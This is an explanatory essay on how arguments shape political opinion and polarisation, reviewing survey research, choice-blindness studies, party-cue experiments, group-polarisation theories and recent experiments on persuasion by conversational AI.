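# How the persuasiveness of arguments shapes political opinion and polarisation, and what it implies for AI assistants

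## What opinions, persuasion and polarisation are, and how they are measured

Political persuasion is the attempt to change what people think about policies, parties or candidates. Social scientists have studied it since at least the 1940s, mostly in speeches, advertisements, newspaper articles and doorstep conversations. In the past few years, many have begun to study persuasion by AI assistants, programs such as ChatGPT and Claude that converse with users in writing and can argue for almost any position on request. Polarisation is the separation of a public into distant or hostile camps. Both subjects bear on an old question: if arguments change minds, why do people who could all read the same arguments still disagree?

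One account holds that people's views on policy depend largely on which arguments they have encountered and found most convincing, and much less on fixed preferences. If that is right, people's views diverge when they encounter different arguments or find different ones convincing, and a machine could change what a whole public thinks by producing arguments faster than any human can.

### Opinions, preferences and arguments

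An opinion is how far a person favours or opposes a stated position, such as "the state should pay for every schoolchild's lunch". Someone who marks 80 on a scale from 0 (complete disagreement) to 100 (complete agreement) has a fairly favourable opinion of that position.

A preference is what a person ultimately wants or values, such as low taxes or poor children doing as well at school as rich ones. Two parents who both want children to finish school can still hold opposite opinions about free school lunches, because only one of them believes the lunches help. Two others can agree on every fact and still disagree because one minds the tax bill more. Surveys record opinions directly, but researchers usually have to infer preferences, so it is hard to tell how much of an opinion depends on preferences.

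An argument offers premises as reasons for a conclusion. In *Persuasion in Parallel*, the political scientist Alexander Coppock (2021) uses the broader term "persuasive information" for facts and arguments designed to move opinion in a particular direction, such as claims about what a policy would do or cost. He distinguishes this from a party cue, information about where a party or its leader stands, used as a reason to take the same position. News that Republicans in Congress support a bill contains no argument about the bill, but usually raises support for it among Republican respondents and lowers support among Democratic ones.

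Arguments are harder to separate from group cues in the media than in theory. In *Conversation Among Critics* (Coppock, Mutz and colleagues, 2023), a discussion of Coppock's book, the political scientist Eunji Kim objected that most persuasive messages in today's media carry group cues. An experiment that tests arguments without these cues therefore presents them in a form people seldom encounter.

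### Persuasiveness, perceived strength and soundness

When people call an argument "strong", it is often unclear what they mean. They may mean its persuasiveness, which is how much it changes the opinions of people who encounter it. They may mean its perceived strength, which is how good people say it is. Or they may mean its soundness, which is whether its premises are true and support its conclusion, regardless of whether it convinces anyone.

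An argument can have high perceived strength but almost no persuasiveness, and also be unsound, as in this invented example: "Northfield gave every pupil a free lunch in 2019, and by 2021 its dropout rate had halved. Free lunches keep children in school." Suppose readers rate its strength at 75 out of 100 because it is concrete and includes a number, but it raises their average opinion of free lunches by only one point because most of the readers it impresses already supported them. Suppose also that both facts about Northfield are true, but the town raised its school-leaving age in 2020. The premises then give little support to the conclusion.

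Researchers have also confused these properties with one another. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of experiments on AI persuasion, warns that readers can rate a message as very persuasive and still not change their own stance. Coppock thinks earlier scholars made the opposite mistake, taking people's dislike of messages that contradict them for rejection of those messages. In his experiments, people's opinions moved towards the messages they disliked as well as the ones they liked.

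Even when the readers who rate each message highest also change their opinions the most, the less persuasive of two messages can have the higher average rating. For example, one message might average 70 for strength and move opinion by three points, while another averages 60 and moves it by six.

An argument's soundness has to be tested separately from its persuasiveness. The social psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo wrote sets of "strong" and "weak" arguments for their experiments. *A Normative And Empirical Approach To Petty And Cacioppo's 'Strong' And 'Weak' Arguments* (2002) first examined whether the strong ones were better as arguments, and then tested by experiment whether argument strength affected persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) checked the factual claims in thousands of persuasive conversations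 and found that accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with opinion change. Accuracy is only half of soundness, since true claims can still fail to support the conclusion, as at Northfield.

### How a persuasion experiment works

People who agree with an article they have read may have been convinced by it, or they may have chosen to read it because they already agreed. Researchers can separate these explanations by randomly assigning each participant to a treatment group, which sees the argument, or a control group, which does not. With enough participants, the two groups are alike on average in everything else, such as age, party, stubbornness and what else they have read. The persuasive effect is the treatment group's average opinion afterwards minus the control group's.

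Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, applied this design to 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Each participant was randomly assigned one political issue, rated their agreement on a three-question scale from 0 to 100, and explained their view in their own words. Those in the main treatment groups then had a conversation of two to ten turns with an AI instructed to argue for a set position, and answered the same questions again. The researchers could adjust for each person's initial answers, which makes the estimate more precise.

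People's answers before and after an argument can differ for reasons unrelated to it, because they reconsider or tick a slightly different number the second time. The control group's answers drift in the same way, so subtracting its average change removes the drift. In the 2026 experiments, the control group also chatted with an AI, but about a neutral subject, so the comparison leaves out any effect of simply talking to a machine.

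Randomised experiments can still give biased results. Participants who find the argument irritating may quit before the last question, which leaves a more agreeable group behind. In the 2026 experiments, between 3.5% and 5% of participants dropped out before the end, and in two of the four experiments the rate differed between conditions. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore calculated bounds that allow for selective dropout, and the AI was still more persuasive than the human persuaders. Participants may also give the answers they think the researchers want, but this does not easily explain why part of the effect was still detectable months later.

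### A worked example

In an invented experiment on free school lunches, a treatment group and a control group of a thousand people each begin with an average opinion of 50. After the treatment group reads an argument in favour, its average is 56, while the control group's has drifted to 51. The persuasive effect is 56 − 51 = 5 points, because one point of the treatment group's six-point rise would have happened without the argument.

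Researchers can also express the effect in standard deviations by dividing it by the standard deviation of people's answers, which is roughly the typical distance between one person's answer and the average. If the standard deviation is 25 points here, the effect is 5 ÷ 25 = 0.2 standard deviations. This unit lets researchers compare studies that use different scales, but it depends on how much people disagreed to begin with. On an issue where the standard deviation was only 10 points, the same five-point effect would be 0.5 standard deviations.

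The term "percentage points" is ambiguous, because researchers use it both for points on a 0 to 100 agreement scale and for the share of people who say yes. On a yes-or-no question, an effect of five percentage points means that five more people in every hundred say yes. If the public is evenly split on the question, the standard deviation is 50 points, so the effect is 0.1 standard deviations. Coppock calls an effect small when it is around five percentage points or a tenth of a standard deviation, and these two thresholds are equal on an evenly split yes-or-no question.

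An average also conceals who moved. The five-point effect could come about in any of these ways:

| What the argument does to the 1,000 people who read it | Total of all shifts | Average shift |
|---|---|---|
| All of them move up 5 points | 5,000 | 5 |
| 100 move up 50 points, 900 stay put | 5,000 | 5 |
| 600 move up 15 points, 400 move down 10 | 9,000 − 4,000 = 5,000 | 5 |

In the first row, hardly anyone changes sides except people already close to the midpoint. In the second, a hundred people might go from 20 to 70, from clear opposition to clear support. In the third, the argument backfires on four readers in ten. Gelman, Hullman and Kennedy (2023) make the same point in *Causal quartets* with a drug that raises survival by 25 percentage points. It could save 250 patients in every thousand and do nothing for the rest, or save 350 and kill 100.

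The average alone cannot separate these cases, because no one can be observed both with and without the argument. Researchers can narrow the possibilities by estimating effects within subgroups or by counting how many people cross the midpoint. In the 2026 experiments, 48% of the people who at first opposed the AI's position supported it after the conversation, compared with 24–34% for the various groups of human persuaders. These shares have no control group subtracted, so they include some people who would have switched sides anyway. The average also depends on who took part, as Gelman and colleagues stress. The same argument will have a larger average effect in a sample full of undecided people than in a sample of activists.

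### Kinds of polarisation

Issue polarisation is growing distance between people's opinions on policy, with fewer people in the middle. Some authors call it ideological polarisation. The definition combines dispersion, which is how widely opinions spread, and bimodality, which is whether they gather around two peaks. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of mathematical models of opinion, follows earlier political science in measuring the two separately. If everyone agrees, both are at their minimum, and if half the public sits at 0 and half at 100, both are at their maximum. Between those extremes, the choice of measure matters because groups with the same dispersion can differ in bimodality. For example, ten people with opinions of 5, 15, 25 and so on up to 95 have a standard deviation of about 29, and so do ten people split evenly between 21 and 79, but only the second group has two peaks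 with nobody in the middle.

Another approach measures how far apart groups, usually parties, are. *Mass Polarization across Time and Space* (Mehlhaff, 2025) defines polarisation as a property of the relations between groups, and estimates ideological and affective polarisation separately for 92 countries.

Affective polarisation is growing dislike between supporters of rival parties, whatever their opinions on policy. Researchers usually measure it with a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate their warmth towards each party's supporters from 0 to 100. The score is the difference between the two ratings, so someone who gives their own side 80 and the other side 30 scores 50. *Political polarization and mental wellbeing* (2026) lists other measures, including ratings of opponents' character and questions about willingness to mix with them. It also distinguishes perceived polarisation,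 which is how far apart people believe the two sides are. People often overestimate this distance.

People's dislike of the other party can change while their opinions stay the same. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) had 1,983 American partisans talk with a chatbot that posed as a supporter of one party or the other. When it posed as an opponent who agreed with them, affective polarisation ended up 5.3 points lower than when it posed as an ally who agreed. Participants' positions barely moved, and the drop in dislike had faded a month later. The thermometer score can also fall because people feel less warmly towards their own side, which is mostly what happened when the chatbot posed as an ally who disagreed.

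Group polarisation, which is distinct from these, is the shift of a like-minded group towards a more extreme version of its starting view after discussion. If five supporters of free lunches have an average opinion of 70 before a discussion and 80 after it, group polarisation has occurred, even though no opponent took part. The five may even agree with one another more closely than before. If discussion among a separate group of opponents also moves their average from 30 to 20, issue polarisation grows.

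### Moving together without moving closer

Persuasion can change people's opinions without bringing them closer together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that supporters of one party average 70 on free school lunches and supporters of another average 30. Both groups read that free lunches reduce the dropout rate, and both averages rise five points, to 75 and 35. The gap is still 40 points. In Yale Alumni Magazine's *Don't argue just talk data*, Coppock used the school-lunch case to illustrate his view that people on opposite sides respond to the same information in the same direction and by about the same amount.

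Shifts of "about" the same size can still widen the gap between two groups. In one of his experiments, participants read a newspaper article by Senator Rand Paul in favour of a flat tax, a single rate of income tax. Among participants recruited online, Republicans moved 1.13 points towards the flat tax on a seven-point scale and Democrats moved 0.54. Both estimates are clearly above zero, so the article did not backfire with either party as a whole. But Republicans already liked the idea more and moved about twice as far, so the gap grew. Among policy professionals, Republicans moved 0.52 points and Democrats 0.29, though the smaller estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect. John Sides, another of the book's critics, pointed out that unequal movement in the same direction can narrow a gap or widen it, with quite different political consequences.

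Long-run polls show similar patterns. Coppock reports that support for same-sex marriage rose by 30 percentage points among Democrats and 19 among Republicans between 2001 and 2017, widening the gap between the parties by 11 points. On abortion, the parties had almost identical average opinions in the 1970s and 1980s and have since moved in opposite directions. These averages could have diverged without anyone changing their mind, if people with firm views on abortion changed party instead. Polls that question different people each year cannot distinguish between changes of opinion and changes of party.

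Diana Mutz asked her fellow critics how consensus is ever possible if everyone moves in parallel. Andrew Little answered that theoretical results about people converging as they learn usually concern beliefs about facts. Jamie Druckman thought that shared information might bring agreement on facts but not on policy, where people's values differ. If he is right, the remaining 40-point gap between the two parties on school lunches reflects what each side wants, and more arguments will not close it. The rival explanation is that the two sides started with different arguments in mind.

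## Do opinions follow arguments or fixed preferences?

The idea that the two parties disagree because they started with different arguments in mind rests on three premises about how people form opinions:

1. On most political issues, people have no ready answer stored in memory. When someone asks, they build one from the considerations that come to mind.
2. Each consideration works as an argument for or against the position, and some weigh more than others.
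3. Changing which arguments a person holds therefore changes the person's opinion.

*A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, by the political scientists John Zaller and Stanley Feldman (1992), defines a consideration as a reason for favouring one side of an issue. Someone who happens to think of Pentagon waste while answering a question about defence spending may decide on that basis alone. The opposing view is that people already know what they want, because of their values, interests or party, and find arguments afterwards to justify it.

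### Opinion as a weighted sum

Expectancy-value theory, which the psychologist Martin Fishbein developed in the 1960s, puts the premises into mathematical form. It treats an attitude as a weighted combination of arguments for and against, as Banisch and Olbrich (2017) explain in *Opinion Polarization by Learning from Social Feedback*. The usual formula is:

opinion = b₁e₁ + b₂e₂ + … + bₙeₙ

Here b is how likely the person thinks it is that the policy has a particular consequence, from 0 to 1, and e is how good or bad the person thinks that consequence would be, for example from −10 to +10. A positive total means that the person favours the policy. Suppose Anna, an invented voter, is thinking about free lunches for every schoolchild:

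| Consequence Anna has in mind | Likelihood (b) | Value (e) | b × e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor children concentrate better | 0.8 | +5 | +4.0 |
| Taxes go up | 0.9 | −3 | −2.7 |
| Schools throw away uneaten food | 0.5 | −2 | −1.0 |
| Total | | | +0.3 |

Anna is barely in favour. A friend then tells her that universal lunches spare poor children the embarrassment of being singled out. If she thinks this 60% likely and gives it a value of +4, her total rises by 2.4 to 2.7. If she had instead read that lunches do little for concentration, and lowered her estimate of the likelihood that they improve it from 80% to 40%, her total would have fallen to −1.7 and she would have opposed the policy, even though her values are the same in both cases.

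Her neighbour Ben considers the same four consequences and thinks they are exactly as likely as she does, but he dislikes higher taxes much more, rating them −8. His total is −1.8, so he opposes the policy. An argument could still change his mind by convincing him that the chance of a tax rise is below 67.5%, which would make his total positive.

The e terms in the formula are preferences, so anyone who accepts the formula accepts that opinions depend partly on preferences. Someone who thinks opinions follow arguments therefore has to argue that people disagree mainly because they have different considerations in mind and find different consequences likely, and less because they value those consequences differently.

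Zaller and Feldman instead assume that people average the considerations that come to mind. If someone has two arguments worth +4 each in mind, a third worth +1 raises the sum from 8 to 9 but lowers the average from 4 to 3. If people average, adding a weak argument to two good ones makes the case less persuasive.

### Unstable answers

Much of the evidence that people lack stored answers comes from asking the same people the same survey question more than once. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), Philip Converse reported on Americans who answered the same policy questions about every two years. On a typical question, only about 65% took the same side twice in a row, compared with the 50% expected if they had tossed a coin. From voting records, he estimated that 90% of members of Congress would have been consistent.

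Converse also noticed that people's answers in the first interview predicted their answers in the third as well as answers in the second interview did. If people had been gradually changing their minds, answers two years apart should have matched better than answers four years apart. He concluded that on each issue a minority has a perfectly stable opinion and nearly everyone else answers at random. A question about the roles of government and private business in housing and electricity fitted this model almost perfectly, and the others came fairly close. Under this model, thirteen matches in twenty would mean that only about 30% of people have a real opinion, because those 30% always match and half of the other 70% match by luck.

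This is evidence against fixed opinions on policy, but it gives little support to the view that opinions follow arguments, because people who answer as if at random are not weighing arguments.

Zaller and Feldman proposed instead that opinions are unstable because most people hold arguments on both sides, and different ones come to mind on different days. One teacher in their 1987 survey wanted more government spending because of a crisis in education. A month later the same teacher wanted cuts because government was too big, and did not mention education.

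The survey interviewed 457 people in May and 360 in June about job guarantees, government services and aid to black Americans. Interviewers randomly assigned participants to describe what came to mind either before or after answering. Between 36% and 48% of those who described their thoughts afterwards showed some sign of conflict, such as making points on both sides, compared with about three-quarters of those who described them first. People's remarks also tended to favour the side they chose. The correlation averaged about 0.7 for remarks made after answering and 0.4 for remarks made before, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

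A survey question can also bring a consideration to mind. In a Cold War experiment that Zaller and Feldman recount, 37% of Americans were willing to let communist reporters work in the United States. The figure was 73% when interviewers first asked whether Russia should admit American reporters, presumably because that question made people think about fairness.

Zaller developed these ideas into the receive-accept-sample model in his 1992 book, *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*. People receive a political message if they pay enough attention. They accept it unless they notice that it conflicts with their political leanings, which often requires knowing which side it came from. When asked for an opinion, they sample the considerations they have accepted and answer from whichever come to mind. Attentive people hear more messages and are better at recognising those from the other side,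 so the considerations they accept tend to favour their own side. In this model, arguments determine the answer, but party leaders strongly influence which arguments people hold.

### Defending an answer one never gave

People can fail to notice when their answers to moral questions are reversed, which suggests that some of those answers don't come from stored opinions. Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, gave 160 people in Sweden a paper survey on moral questions. They then used a magic trick to reverse two of the statements, so that people who had rejected a statement appeared to have agreed with it. When asked to explain their answers, 69% of participants missed at least one of the two reversals, and many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had said minutes earlier. The researchers call this failure to notice "choice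 blindness".

Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) repeated the trick during a Swedish general election, in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*. They altered people's answers on issues that divided the left-wing and right-wing coalitions, so that each person's overall score favoured the coalition they opposed. Participants detected at most 22% of the altered answers, and 92% accepted the false score as their own. Afterwards, 48% were willing to consider switching coalition, whereas opinion polls at the time found at most 10% of voters open to switching.

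In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018), Strandberg and colleagues found that people's opinions were still closer to the false answers a week later. The shift was considerably larger among participants whom the experimenters had asked to give arguments for those answers. Some participants may have noticed that the answers were false and been too polite to say so, but politeness is a poor explanation for a shift that lasted a week.

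These experiments are strong evidence that many people do not consult a stored answer. They also pose a problem for the view that opinions follow arguments, because the participants invented arguments to fit an opinion they believed they already had. People may do the same in ordinary surveys, which could partly explain why Zaller and Feldman found that people's remarks matched their answers more closely when made after answering than before, though they attribute much of the difference to errors in recording the answers. But the invented arguments did seem to help the new opinion last.

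### Stable values and material interests

The political scientist Christopher Achen and others had a good reply to Converse. They argued that people have steady underlying attitudes, which vague survey questions measure badly. If everyone had a stable view but answered with some random error, Converse's pattern would still appear, because the errors in the third interview would be no more related to those in the second than to those in the first. Converse had anticipated part of this objection. He found that people who had brought up an issue unprompted gave much more stable answers to the same questions, so the wording could not fully explain the instability.

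Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008), in *The Strength of Issues*, gave the critics better evidence. They averaged each person's answers to many questions on one broad subject, such as the government's role in the economy. The averages became more stable as more questions were included, until they were nearly as stable as party loyalties. Someone who wavers over a particular housing bill may therefore have a settled attitude to government intervention in general. This limits the first premise to specific policies. It does not show that the settled attitude is a value, because someone who has remembered the same arguments for years would also give stable answers on average.

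Values can also fail to settle an opinion because they conflict. Zaller and Feldman quote the political scientist Jennifer Hochschild's interviews with a man who could not decide whether the state should guarantee incomes. He thought the rich were mostly undeserving, but he was also angry at "welfare cheats". Both feelings may have been stable, but his opinion on the policy still depended on which one was foremost in his mind.

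Material self-interest usually predicts political opinions poorly. In *The Role of Self-Interest in Social and Political Attitudes*, Sears and Funk (1991) reviewed the research and found that self-interest mattered mainly when the personal stakes were large and clear, as when homeowners voted on cutting their own property taxes. In the 1987 survey, unemployed people had no more to say about job guarantees than anyone else.

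### Party loyalty

Party loyalty is the most serious rival explanation, because it can account for both why people's answers on policy are unstable and why partisans still take opposite sides. In Converse's data, party loyalty was far more stable than opinion on any policy. In Geoffrey Cohen's *Party Over Policy* (2003), students who weren't told which party backed a welfare policy judged it by its content and their own ideology. Those who knew their party's position adopted it almost regardless of whether the policy was generous or harsh, and denied that the party had influenced them.

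Donald Trump's first presidential campaign gave researchers an unusual way to separate party from ideology, because he had taken both liberal and conservative positions on several issues. In *Does Party Trump Ideology*, Barber and Pope (2018) randomly assigned participants to learn of a liberal statement by Trump, a conservative one or neither, then asked for their own views. The survey covered 1,300 Americans and subjects such as abortion, guns and the minimum wage (BYU News, *Does political party trump ideology*). Some participants learned, for instance, that Trump supported a minimum wage above $10 an hour. Many people moved towards whichever position they saw, especially strong Republicans, people who approved of Trump, those who knew little about politics and self-described conservatives. Barber and Pope concluded that group loyalty motivates opinion more than ideological principle does.

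Well-informed people may also be following their party. Zaller (2012), in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, examined the best-informed quarter of voters in a 2008 survey. Among those who did not support higher taxes on the rich, 73% wanted to limit abortion, compared with 16% of those who supported higher taxes. It is hard to think of an argument about taxes that settles the abortion question, and Zaller suspects that people adopt these combinations of views from political leaders. He acknowledges that shared values could produce the same pattern.

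People might also hold an opinion only because their friends approve of it. In Banisch and Olbrich's computer simulations, agents became more attached to an opinion when their neighbours agreed with it and less attached when they did not. The population could polarise into two firmly opposed camps without anyone exchanging arguments. The simulations do not show how often real people form opinions this way.

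### When a leader and an argument disagree

Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023) tested whether party loyalty stops people from taking arguments seriously, and published the results as *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*. If loyalty had this effect, an argument against a party's position should be less persuasive when people know their leader's view. The study used 24 policy issues and 48 messages, and more than 5,000 people who had voted for Trump or Joe Biden in 2020 each gave an opinion on five of the issues (Tappin and Rand, *Have we become too partisan to be swayed*, MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy). Before answering, participants saw their leader's position, a message arguing against it, both or neither. For example, some Trump voters read that a Senate report had found waterboarding rarely produced reliable intelligence,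 and some of them also learned that Trump supported waterboarding.

The leader's position often moved people more than the message did. But the message moved them by about the same amount whether or not they knew their leader disagreed. *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)* (Brailey and Kelly, 2024) reproduced the results and found they held up under further checks. Real party cues may be harder to overcome. As *Research finds Americans are more receptive to counter-partisan messages than previously thought* (2023) points out, participants learned only the leader's position, whereas partisan media usually also justify it.

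The researchers infer that a leader's position influences people because it gives them useful information. A voter who has no time to study a banking bill might reason that her party shares her aims and has read the bill, so its support suggests the bill would serve those aims. This reasoning is an argument, often a reasonable one, and in the formula it raises her estimate of how likely the bill is to have consequences she wants.

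There is some evidence for this interpretation. Tappin and Hewitt, in *Estimating the Persistence of Party Cue Influence in a Panel Survey Experiment*, showed people where Trump and Barack Obama stood on five issues, chosen because party cues were known to affect opinions on them. Opinions moved by about half a point on a seven-point scale, and about half of that effect remained three days later among the 773 people who completed both surveys. The effect lasted just as well among people who had not stated an opinion the first time, so they were not just repeating an earlier answer. This suggests that people learned something from the cue, though they may have learned only which side they were supposed to be on.

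The experiment with opposing messages also leaves open why cues work. Suppose loyalty adds two points to a person's support for any policy the leader backs. An argument worth one point against the policy would then lower support by one point with or without the cue, which fits the pattern Tappin, Berinsky and Rand found. Their result is evidence against loyalty distorting how people process an argument, but it doesn't show whether loyalty also affects support directly.

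If a party's endorsement, a friend's approval and a catchy slogan all count as arguments whenever they change someone's mind, then opinions follow arguments by definition, and the claim can't be tested. To make it testable, an argument has to give a reason that bears on the merits of the policy, and the informational explanation of cues has to make predictions that could fail. For example, people who know a policy's details should rely less on their party, and they should discount a leader who is no better informed than they are. The evidence so far is mixed. Barber and Pope found that people who knew little about politics followed Trump more, as the informational explanation predicts. But the students in Cohen's study followed their party even when they had the policy's details.

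Opinions that people take from their party may also matter less than surveys suggest. Zaller cites the political scientist Gabriel Lenz's finding that partisans adopt their leaders' positions but give those positions little weight when they vote. Arguments may have an advantage over time as well. Andrew Little suggested in Coppock and colleagues' discussion that a cue's effect is limited once people know it, but people can always encounter a new argument.

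### Three hard cases

A landlord who opposes rent control may say that it reduces the supply of housing. That might be true, and he might believe it, but losing rental income probably matters more to him. One test is to ask whether he would still object if the law exempted his buildings. If not, the supply argument had little influence on his opinion. Arguments can change even this sort of opinion when people are wrong about their interests. The landlord, for example, might not have noticed that the law already exempts small landlords like him.

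For a believer who thinks that abortion kills a person, that consideration outweighs all the others. Evidence about clinic safety or the cost of raising a child will hardly move her, even if she accepts it. Her opinion depends on a belief about the moral status of a fetus, though it can look like a fixed preference. If she came to doubt that belief, her opinion might change completely. That would take a religious or philosophical argument, which political campaigns seldom offer. Zaller finds signs that some citizens resist their leaders' attempts to change their opinion on abortion, though he thinks they are probably a small fraction.

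The formula often predicts that a voter who loses an argument will keep her opinion. If her reasons for a policy add up to +6 and an opponent refutes one worth +2, she still has +4 and should still support the policy, though less strongly. She may also suspect that a better debater on her side would have had an answer. But if she lost one reason after another and her opinion never moved, it probably didn't depend on those reasons.

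In experiments, arguments change the average person's opinion slightly. In one experiment, which PsyPost reported in *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (2026), arguments against people's existing views shifted those views by roughly 2.5 to 4 percentage points. This supports the third premise, but such a small shift does not explain why one person started at 80 and another at 20. The difference could come from the hundreds of arguments they had heard before, or from something other than arguments.

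### The arguments a sceptic has already heard

People who still oppose a policy after hearing many arguments for it can seem beyond persuasion even when the arguments are persuasive, because anyone they convinced is no longer an opponent. Suppose a thousand people oppose a policy and hear three arguments for it in turn, each of which convinces a fifth of those still opposed. The number of opponents falls to 800, then 640, then 512. Anyone who interviews the remaining 512 will find that they all rejected every argument they heard, although each argument convinced a fifth of the people who still opposed the policy when they heard it.

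The arguments in circulation may also be poorly suited to the people who are still unconvinced. The essay *Why your favorite arguments aren't most likely to land* points out that supporters of a policy usually give the reasons that convinced them, but anyone who finds those reasons convincing probably supports it already. Few liberals, for example, look for conservative arguments for a higher minimum wage. The essay's author, who leans left, recalls being about eighteen before hearing a defence of conservatism that seemed reasonable, namely that old customs may serve purposes nobody can explain.

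Sceptics' past resistance is therefore weaker evidence of fixed preferences than it appears. It is still some evidence, because if people differ in stubbornness, the 512 will be more stubborn on average than the original thousand. The claim that opinions follow arguments also becomes untestable again if every failure to persuade only means that the right argument has yet to be found. Researchers can test whether sceptics' preferences are fixed by giving them arguments they have not heard and measuring whether their opinions change.

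### The claim that survives

The evidence supports a narrower claim than the three premises. When people are asked about a specific policy they have thought little about and have no obvious stake in, their answers depend heavily on which considerations come to mind. In these cases, a new argument moves average opinion a little, even when it contradicts a party leader. People's values and interests affect how much weight they give each consideration. Parties influence opinion by supplying considerations and probably also through loyalty itself. When a single interest or moral belief outweighs everything else, only an argument that bears on it is likely to make much difference.

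## How does exchanging arguments make groups more extreme or split them?

When people discuss politics, they hear arguments they had not thought of. If each new argument moves opinion a little, discussion should change what a group thinks. When a group already leans one way, discussion usually makes it lean further, although it could also bring the members closer together.

In 1961, James Stoner found that people recommended considerably riskier choices after discussing dilemmas in groups than they had alone. One dilemma was whether an engineer should leave a secure job for a new company that would pay much more but might fail, and people had to say what chance of success would justify the risk. Psychologists called the effect the "risky shift" until Myers and Arenson showed in 1972 that discussing some dilemmas makes groups more cautious. Both shifts are cases of group polarisation, in which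 discussion moves a group further in the direction it already leaned.

*The Effects of Repeated Expressions on Attitude Polarization During Group Discussions* (Brauer, Judd and Gliner, 1995) reports that more than 200 studies have found that group discussion makes attitudes more extreme. In one study, French students who liked Charles de Gaulle and disliked Americans felt more strongly about both after talking. In another, people with similar racial attitudes talked among themselves, and the gap between the more and less prejudiced groups grew.

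### New arguments or social comparison?

The psychologists Eugene Burnstein and Amiram Vinokur explained group polarisation with persuasive arguments theory. Every issue has a pool of arguments, and each person knows only some of them. People who lean the same way mostly know arguments for their own side, but not all the same ones. When they talk, each learns new reasons for what they already thought.

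Suppose five supporters of free school lunches each know two arguments for the policy and one against. If opinion is the number of arguments for minus the number against, divided by the total, each of them starts at (2 − 1) ÷ 3 = 0.33 on a scale from −1 to +1. What happens when they share everything they know depends on how much their arguments overlap:

| What the five know beforehand | What each knows afterwards | Opinion afterwards |
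|---|---|---|
| Same two arguments for, same one against | 2 for, 1 against | 0.33 |
| Ten different arguments for, same one against | 10 for, 1 against | 0.82 |
| Ten different arguments for, five different against | 10 for, 5 against | 0.33 |

Only the second group becomes more extreme. If people average their arguments, a like-minded group becomes more extreme only when the share of arguments favouring its side is higher among those its members learn than among those they already knew. This is likely under persuasive arguments theory, which holds that people mostly voice the arguments that favour their own view. In the third group, the five arguments against might then never come up.

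The rival explanation is social comparison. People like to see themselves as somewhat better than average, in whichever direction their group admires. The psychologist Roger Brown wrote that to be virtuous is to be "different from the mean—in the right direction and to the right degree". Someone who thinks of herself as unusually generous towards poor children may discover in a discussion that everyone else is just as generous. She then has to take a more generous position to stay ahead, and so do the others, so the group can become more extreme without anyone learning a new argument.

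*Understanding Group Polarization with Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks* (Proietti, 2016) describes the design that experiments on the two theories usually follow. Participants state the odds at which they would take a risky option and write down arguments on both sides. The researchers circulate these arguments, and participants rate how persuasive and novel each one is, then state their odds again. The shift in odds is larger when participants rate the arguments as more persuasive and more novel, and talking face to face does not increase it further. But the ratings only measure how strong the arguments seem to participants, who may rate an argument highly because it agrees with the view they have just moved towards.

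Other experiments tested the effect of arguments separately from the effect of knowing what other people think. In work that Burnstein and Vinokur published in 1973, people shifted after encountering new arguments even though they did not know the other members' positions. Other researchers found that people also shifted after seeing only the average or the spread of other people's answers, without any discussion.

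Burnstein and Vinokur replied that people who learn that others disagree with them try to work out why, and so think of new arguments themselves. This reply could explain away almost any result that contradicted the theory, so they tested it in 1975. Participants who learned what others had chosen shifted if they could then write down arguments about the same dilemma, but not if they had to write about a different one. This is good evidence that knowing other people's positions is not enough to cause a shift, although participants who were busy with another dilemma may also have had less time to compare themselves with others.

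The social comparison explanation also relies on the observation that people admire choices more extreme than those they expect others to make. *What Do Differences Between Own, Admired, and Attributed Choices Have to Do with Group Induced Shifts in Choice?* reports two experiments suggesting a different reason for this admiration, which is that people assume anyone who makes an extreme choice must have good reasons.

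In 1977, Glenn Sanders and Robert Baron argued that both processes matter, because comparison gives people the motive to shift and arguments make shifting easier. In *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization*, Burnstein and Vinokur answered that comparison is not necessary, which the 1973 result supports, and not sufficient, which the 1975 result supports.

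### Groups with two sides

Both theories predict that a like-minded group will become more extreme, so studying such groups does little to show which theory is right. Vinokur and Burnstein therefore formed groups in which about half the members favoured each side. If people compare themselves with their own side, members should try to outdo their side's average, and the gap between the sides should widen. If people respond to arguments, the gap should narrow, because the other side's arguments should be mostly unfamiliar to them.

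*Depolarization of attitudes in groups* reports two such experiments with 455 students. The two sides moved much closer together. The usual group polarisation also appeared, but it was small by comparison. The sides converged less on widely discussed topics, which fits persuasive arguments theory, because people have already heard most of the arguments about them.

A defender of social comparison theory could argue that the students compared themselves with everyone in the room, in which case social comparison would not predict a wider gap. Still, these experiments are the strongest evidence for persuasive arguments theory, because that theory predicted a result that differs from ordinary group polarisation.

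Daniel Isenberg's 1986 meta-analysis of studies on both explanations concluded that comparison contributes, as Sanders and Baron argued, but that arguments tend to have the larger effect, as Burnstein and Vinokur argued. Both claims are therefore probably right.

### Persuading oneself by talking

Brauer and colleagues suspected that merely hearing themselves talk makes members of a discussion group more extreme. They put 140 students into 35 groups of four who broadly agreed on five political issues, such as national health care. The students met repeatedly in pairs, and each spoke for 30 seconds on an assigned issue. The researchers varied how often each student spoke about an issue and how often they heard others talk about it.

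Afterwards, the students' opinions were about one point further from the midpoint, out of a maximum of 14, on the issues they had discussed than on those they had not. Each time a student spoke about an issue, their opinion moved another 0.09 points from the midpoint, so speaking six times added about half a point. Each additional person they heard from added 0.21 points, though this estimate narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Hearing about an issue more often had no reliable effect.

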